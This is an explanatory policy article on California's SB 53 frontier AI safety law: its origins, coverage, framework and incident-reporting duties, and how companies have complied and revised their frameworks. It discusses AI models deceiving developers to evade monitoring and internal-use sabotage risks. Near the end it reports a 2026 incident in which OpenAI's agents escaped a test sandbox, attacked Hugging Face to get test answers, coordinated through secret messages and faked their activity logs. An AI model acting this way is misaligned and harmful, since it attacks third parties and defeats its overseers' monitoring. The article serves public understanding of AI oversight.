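# California's SB 53: making AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks legally binding

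## From voluntary promises to a California law

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework, a written account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. Each company designs its own framework; the state prescribes the topics it must cover but sets no safety standard. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and they may not retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first state to pass a statute specifically on the safety and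 transparency of "frontier" AI, the industry's term for the most advanced models.

Leading companies had promised to do much of this before any law required it. SB 53 turns those promises into legal requirements. Its author settled on this approach after Newsom vetoed a stricter bill.

### The companies' own frameworks

A safety framework relies on conditional promises. The company specifies in advance a capability that would make a model dangerous, which the industry calls a capability threshold, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot rule out that it has, the company applies safeguards it also chose in advance, such as tighter security around the model or filters on its output.

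*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025 it saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the safeguards required at that threshold. By May it could not rule out that need, so it added the safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Google had set a threshold for cyberattacks at a model that cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, and it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning level below that threshold. Each company chose its own threshold, ran the tests and decided what the results meant.

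Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. That month, at an AI safety summit held in Seoul by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with firms from Europe, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), each company promised to publish a framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a system at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The governments present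 agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds, but they aimed only to develop proposals for later discussion, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The commitments were voluntary. A company that published late, loosened its thresholds or ignored its own framework risked criticism and little else.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, first tried to require much more than publication. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, summarizes SB 1047's requirements. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut the model down completely, and reasonable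 measures to prevent "critical harm". Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such harm. The bill would have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and set auditing standards, and the state would have updated the definition of a covered model each year by regulation. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that took $100 million of computing to train. Critics singled out the shutdown requirement, calling it technically infeasible and, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, a barrier to open-source development.

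Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing the most basic tasks would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. But he accepted much of Wiener's case, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a state law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

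In the press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted rules based on a model's dangers and uses instead of its size. Wiener's argument about voluntary commitments bears more directly on SB 53. He said the large AI companies had made "admirable commitments", but that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

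### The governor's working group

Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to provide the analysis he wanted: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The group took no position on any bill.

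It started from what an earlier international report on AI safety had called the "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early on thin evidence may pass useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them too late to prevent the harm. Bommasani and colleagues proposed policies that would produce more evidence through public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and reporting of harms. They had reason to think evidence was short, since a 2024 index of 14 major developers gave average openness scores of 47% on risks, 31% on measures against those risks, and 15% on the effects of models once in use.

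The group called its approach "trust but verify". It reasoned that developers know their own technology best, so policy should draw on their expertise and recognise good practice. It also said outsiders need the means to check developers' claims, including independent evaluation, legal protection for researchers who test models, and protection for whistleblowers.

The group used the tobacco industry as a warning. Tobacco companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first regulation, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the packet. Disclosure came largely through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Some commenters found the comparison unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily,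 and the group itself said it was not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives. The analogy requires only that a company knows more about its product's risks than the public does and earns money from selling it. The group also concluded from tobacco that disclosure alone is insufficient because companies can distort the evidence, which supports independent checks of a kind that SB 53 left out.

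The group also recommended adverse event reporting, like the systems that collect reports of aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. Developers would have to report harmful incidents, and users could choose to. The state would learn of dangers nobody had listed beforehand, and reporting would cost a company little until something went wrong. The group advised starting with a narrow set of reportable harms so that trivial reports would not bury important ones, and warned that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory.

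### From the July bill to the September bargain

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Until July it dealt with whistleblowers and with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. On 9 July, three weeks after the working group reported, he announced a much larger bill. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the new duties as a way to codify the promises companies had made at Seoul and to create "a level playing field". The reasoning is that a company that spends months on safety tests can lose ground to a rival that skips them, and a duty on both removes some of the rival's advantage. Anthropic later endorsed the bill on similar grounds. In the findings that open the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Legislature justified the law on the grounds that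 the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expanded the bill further at a hearing on 16 July. According to the committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), it added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to form, and a revenue test to spare small startups. The amended bill required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down but, unlike SB 1047, did not require them to have that ability.

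Then the bill shrank. The committee wrote in September that the latest changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. The main changes were these:

| | Before the September amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
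| Power to change who falls under the law | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblower rules | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if death or injury results |
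| Assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

Under the revised reporting rules, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can still count as an incident before anyone is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The final text also broadened the definition of a catastrophe, against the general direction of the changes. It lowered the threshold from death or serious injury to more than 100 people, as in the July bill, to more than 50.

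The Senate approved the amended bill 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047.

### Which developers and which risks

SB 53 classifies developers first by computing power and then by revenue. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a *frontier developer*. A *large frontier developer* is one whose revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models, report critical safety incidents and comply with the whistleblower rules. Only large frontier developers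 must write and follow a framework, and only they face the law's civil penalties.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
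- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition would not cover a thousand separate frauds of $1 million each, or biased decisions or faked images, however common. It does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This follows the working group's advice to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as a search engine. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

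### The dispute over the revenue test

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that the law should apply according to a model's risk, not its developer's size. They wrote that a small company can build a model as dangerous as a large company's, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom had raised much the same worry about SB 1047.

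They could cite the governor's own experts. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against generic tests based on the developer, also using DeepSeek as an example, and against relying on computing power alone. But the experts also wrote that a threshold should fit the rule's purpose, and that a revenue or headcount test may suit a rule meant to shield startups. They feared that a size test would cover big companies from other industries that were only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids that problem because revenue matters only once a company has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.

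DeepSeek is a better argument against the computing threshold than against the revenue test. According to the company, the model underlying its R1 system has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. R1 would almost certainly have fallen outside the law regardless of DeepSeek's revenue. The revenue test matters instead for companies that have raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model but have sold little so far, which must report incidents but do not need a safety framework.

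The Legislature accepted part of this argument. In its findings, it said it aimed to track "the very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. The statute therefore requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes. The department must consider, among other things, federal and international thresholds, whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that it applies. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, and it may propose tests based on a model's capabilities.

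The department can only advise, whereas the July bill would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definition of a covered developer. This difference matters less for small companies, because the July bill would have barred the Attorney General from extending the definition to less wealthy developers without a new law. If those developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have been required to alert the Legislature.

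## The duty to publish and follow a framework

The central duty in SB 53 falls only on large frontier developers. Section 22757.12(a) of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering its frontier models. Companies had already promised at Seoul to write and publish such documents. The requirement to "implement" and "comply with" the framework makes its contents legally binding, so the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if a company does not do what it stated it would do.

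The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. building national, international and industry-agreed standards into the framework;
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards according to the test results;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
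6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself internally so that all of this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

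The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets each company set its own standards. It does not define what level of capability counts as dangerous, name a test, require any particular safeguard, or forbid the release of a model that fails one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the bill the same way, writing that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. There is presumably some minimum, because the statute defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and a general statement of good intentions would probably not qualify. But the statute does not specify how much detail is enough.

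Under subdivision (b), a company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, even for a change that weakens the framework. The statute does not define "material", and it does not require publication before a change takes effect. On a plain reading, a company could release a model under looser rules weeks before the public sees them.

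### The case for letting companies set the standard

The Legislature found that companies reported unevenly and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". SB 53 standardises less than that phrase suggests, since two companies can cover the same ten headings with different risk thresholds and tests. Its main contribution is to bind every company above the computing and revenue thresholds, including any that never adopted a framework voluntarily.

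Voluntary promises had left the kind of gaps the Legislature described. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that made the Seoul commitments but published no framework. It also notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that customarily describes a model's tests and limits, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A large frontier developer that did either would violate SB 53.

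Senator Wiener's argument about a level playing field concerns companies that keep their promises. Anthropic (2025) expanded on this argument when it endorsed the bill on 8 September. Without a law, it argued, competition would increasingly tempt companies to "dial back" their safety work and tell the public less as their models grew more powerful. If every company must disclose, none gains by disclosing less. Anthropic also preferred disclosure to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. When it published its SB 53 framework in December, it added that the law would prevent companies from "quietly" abandoning such commitments as models improve or competition intensifies.

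These arguments are stronger for disclosure than for safety. Suppose that thorough testing delays a company's new model by three months. SB 53 requires a rival to publish its testing policy, but that policy may call for only a week of testing. The rival would then do about as much disclosure work but far less testing. Publicity might narrow the gap if customers, employees or investors care about it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill, because it already published a framework and would find compliance easier than a company starting from nothing. Still, it asked for stricter rules than it got. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules.

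The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. They and other safety groups had practical reasons to accept such a mild bill, because SB 1047 had failed and the companies' existing promises could not be enforced. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued after the bill passed, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at Berkeley and spoke for herself, expected the law to produce public information that would reveal signs of danger in time.

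Publication also gives groups outside government something to check. Senator Scott Wiener's office contrasted SB 53 with the European Union's AI Act, under which companies disclose their safety plans privately to a regulator. California's disclosures are more general, but anyone can read them.

### Two companies that skip the same test

The duty to comply holds a developer only to what its own framework says. Suppose Alder and Birch are both large frontier developers. Alder's framework reads: "Before releasing a frontier model, we will test whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon." Birch's has the same sentence, but with "may consider testing" in place of "will test." Each company falls behind schedule, skips the test and releases its model. The public faces the same danger from both. Alder has broken the law by not complying with its framework, but Birch has complied with its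 framework, which did not require the test.

One objection is that SB 53 rewards vague promises. A cautious lawyer would advise Alder to change "will" to "may" in its framework, and the better Alder's record of keeping its promises, the less it would gain from putting them in writing. If the law required the test itself, both companies would be in breach.

Defenders of the law can reply that Birch's evasion is public. Researchers, journalists and customers can compare the two frameworks and see that Birch has promised less. Birch must also summarise, in its transparency report on the new model, the risk assessments done under its framework, so the missing test should be apparent there too. Public scrutiny works only if people read the documents and act on what they find, and comparisons can produce different results. Stelling and colleagues rated Meta's framework slightly above Google DeepMind's,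 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a site that scores companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Birch can have a vague framework, but the ban on misleading statements makes it risky to advertise that framework as strict. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and large developers also may not mislead about their compliance with their frameworks. If Birch's chief executive falsely tells reporters that the company tests every model for biological risk, Birch may be in breach. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

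The revision rule makes it harder for Alder to weaken its framework to match Birch's. If Alder replaces "will" with "may", it must publish the new text and justify the change. This protects existing commitments but puts no pressure on Birch to make firmer ones, since Birch's framework was vague from the start and it has no change to justify.

The replies therefore reduce the advantage of vagueness but don't remove it. How serious the objection is depends on how companies write their frameworks and how openly they change them.

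### How firm the companies' promises are

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management group SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them, and governs its decisions. One or two researchers proposed the scores and two others reviewed them. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

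The median score among the twelve companies was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%; xAI scored 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The benchmark is demanding, and the researchers called it aspirational, so a low score does not show that a company is breaking any law. A hypothetical company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had published on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could promise about three times as much as the median framework using only provisions that already exist.

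Much of the weakness was in the same areas as Birch's. Most companies qualified their statements about pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and all scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check. Companies did better on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model. The study measured only what companies had written, so it could have underrated a careful company with a brief framework and overrated a careless one with a well-written framework.

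Companies began loosening their wording before SB 53 could penalise them for breaking firm promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it "will" update its safety cases, the arguments that a model is acceptably safe, as testing turned up new information. By September it had changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". SB 53 gives companies another reason to keep loosening their commitments.

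### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

Two of the leading companies wrote separate documents to comply with SB 53 and kept their better-known policies outside its scope, although the law's supporters described it as codifying the companies' existing frameworks.

Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). To comply with the law, it designated a new Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage or loss of control by AI systems. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, remains what Anthropic calls its "voluntary safety policy", which may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them.

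OpenAI made the same division on 28 May 2026. The company identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and also uses it as the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that the older Preparedness Framework remains the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Under the newer document, if a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it without further safeguards, but the company says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts.

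The new framework appeared almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In February a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

On 30 December, xAI (2025) revised its voluntary risk management framework, renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and stated that it complies with SB 53. Google, Meta and Microsoft also revised their main frameworks in early 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public safety frameworks and related documents of twelve developers, and includes separate compliance frameworks only for Anthropic and OpenAI. This suggests, but does not prove, that Google, Meta and Microsoft each use one document as both their voluntary and their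 legal framework.

The label matters because the duty to comply covers only the legal framework. Anthropic would not violate SB 53 by breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, although a false public statement about keeping that promise might still violate the law's ban on misleading statements. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious commitments voluntary and put more modest ones in the document that the state can enforce.

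### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, less than six months after warning that competition would tempt companies to cut back on safety, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version drops the company's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors.

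Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

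Williams and Freund give reasons in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* to think the change was smaller than it looked. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and the old policy already let it lower its requirements if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They thought it better for a company to drop a commitment openly than to keep one it would not honour. But they also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return.

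SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from retreating from its pause commitment, because the commitment was in its voluntary policy. If it had been in the legal framework, the law would have required a new text and a published justification, both of which Anthropic provided anyway. The episode supports the modest form of the anti-backsliding argument, that companies may retreat but must do so in public, and counts against any stronger form. Anthropic said its problem was that rivals might not match its safeguards, and a law that lets every company choose its own safeguards cannot solve that.

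### Revisions that nobody announces

Even the modest form requires that readers can tell what a company has changed. Zhu tested this by comparing twelve pairs of successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and tracing 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of the change.

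For eight of the twelve pairs, the company had published such an account, and these eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Under a strict standard, which requires an account to show both what changed and in which direction, the accounts did not identify 252 of the changes, or 64%. Under a lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, they missed 118, or 30%. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

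On the strict standard, companies did not announce 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient standard, the gap nearly disappears, at about 33% and 30%. Companies tended to mention the subject of a weakening but leave out the details, which is less damning than hiding it altogether. The coding also calls for caution, because Claude, a model made by one of the companies studied, helped with the first pass, and no second person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Checks with other Claude models changed the totals by only a few points, but those models disagreed more about whether a company had fully announced a change.

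The strict rate of unannounced changes was 60% for revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those completed after. Three pairs before and five after are too few to show that the law made matters worse. The later group also includes Anthropic's voluntary policy, to which the 30-day rule did not apply, but the rate is still 67% (102 of 153 changes) without that revision.

One small change in the later group suggests that a legal minimum can lead a company to weaken a promise. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations".

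The 30-day rule requires a company to explain why it changed its framework, but not to list what changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change that states whether each one strengthens or weakens the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised part of this in their legal frameworks, which commit them to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days. SB 53 requires each company to follow its own framework, so these promises are binding until the company removes them. Anthropic's changelog lists three revisions between March and July 2026, including one to its risk tiers in all four categories. But Anthropic had removed the earlier versions from its website by the time Zhu looked, so readers could not check the changelog against them.

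xAI's revision is the hardest to reconcile with the 30-day rule. The company's December framework allowed deployment only if a model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. xAI (2026) issued a new version on 30 June, and Zhu found that it replaced this threshold with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu counted 44 material changes in all, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no changelog, announcement or other explanation from xAI. Zhu's test of what is material applies to single commitments, while the statute's test applies to the framework as a whole, but with that many changes the difference is unlikely to matter. If xAI published no justification by the end of July, it appears to have broken the rule.

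## Reports to the public and the state, and protection for whistleblowers

The public can read a company's promises in its framework, but to learn whether the company keeps them, outsiders depend on the reports it files and on employees willing to speak up. SB 53 provides four channels for this information, only one of which is public.

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | When | What stays confidential |
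|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | The public | By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model | Passages the developer redacts |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The whole summary |
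| Incident report | Every frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | The report, although the Legislature and governor will receive anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
| Whistleblower disclosure | Covered employees | The Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company | At any time | Reports to the state, with the same yearly totals |

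### What the public sees

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, and give people a way to contact the company. A large frontier developer must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, how far it involved outside evaluators, and what else it did to follow the framework. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document companies already tend to publish with a new model.

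The additional summaries let a reader check a company's conduct against its framework. But the company writes them, and SB 53 does not require it to release the underlying test results, so a reader can more easily tell that a test is missing than that it was run badly.

A company may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The California Legislature assigned no agency to review redactions, so the unredacted text would matter mainly in an investigation or a lawsuit.

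A company does not have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to a third party. Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company can therefore use a model in-house for months before it must report publicly. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

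### Confidential summaries of internal use

Delaney and colleagues argue that a company's internal models can be more dangerous than its public ones. Internal models are often more capable, staff may run them without the usual safety filters, and the models may have access to the company's code, training systems and model weights. Outsiders rarely examine them. A misbehaving model, or an employee misusing one, could sabotage safety research or copy the weights.

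SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office must limit access to the summaries to only those staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The statute does not specify what a summary must contain.

Two research groups have tried to fill that gap. Delaney and colleagues want each company to argue that its internal use is safe by addressing a model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Evidence about means includes the model's hacking ability, evidence about motive includes how it behaves in tests where it appears to have an unmonitored chance to do harm, and evidence about opportunity includes its permissions and the monitoring around it. They expect that as models improve, it will become harder to argue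 that a model lacks the means to cause harm. They also want companies to present the best counterarguments to their own conclusions.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes more specific disclosures about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. A company would disclose, for example, how long its models typically work without human direction, what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and which employees can use the models. These disclosures would be easier to compare across companies than a general argument for safety, but a company could make all of them and still have weak safeguards.

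The default schedule also allows long delays. A company could start using a much more capable model the day after it files a summary, and the state might not learn of it for three months. Delaney and colleagues would keep the quarterly report as a backstop but also require an update within 14 days whenever a new model or a serious incident undermines the previous case for safety.

There are good reasons to keep some of this information confidential. Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing the details could help competitors, or help attackers and misaligned models evade safeguards, so they suggest publishing high-level summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators. Delaney and colleagues would put defences against malicious insiders in a confidential annex, but think the material on AI misbehaviour is better suited to a public summary. SB 53 requires the confidential reports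 but not public summaries of them, although a company's public framework must describe its general approach to internal risk.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report any of four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
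3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The report can be short. It gives the date of the incident, a plain description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so a slow investigation may delay the report.

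Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. It may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. It has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident rules faced their first prominent test in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account, in which the company was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. It meant to keep the test isolated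 from the internet, but the models got online and broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated and added to that account. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents had found a message board where agents left secret messages for one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

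At a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report whenever an AI company is involved in a cybersecurity incident.

For three of the four kinds of incident, the office's view fits the published facts:

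- **Stolen or altered weights.** This requires a death or injury, and nobody has reported one.
- **Catastrophic harm.** The attack resembles conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk lists, because the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. But the known damage is far below the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion.
- **Loss of control.** In ordinary language OpenAI lost control of its agents, but this category also requires a death or injury.

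Deception is the difficult case because it requires no injury. Faking activity logs looks like a deceptive technique against a developer's monitoring, even if the agents' aim was to cheat on a test. The law's exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. A company could argue that a hacking test is meant to elicit attempts to defeat any controls the model meets, but that reading would exempt much behaviour that the test's designers did not want or expect.

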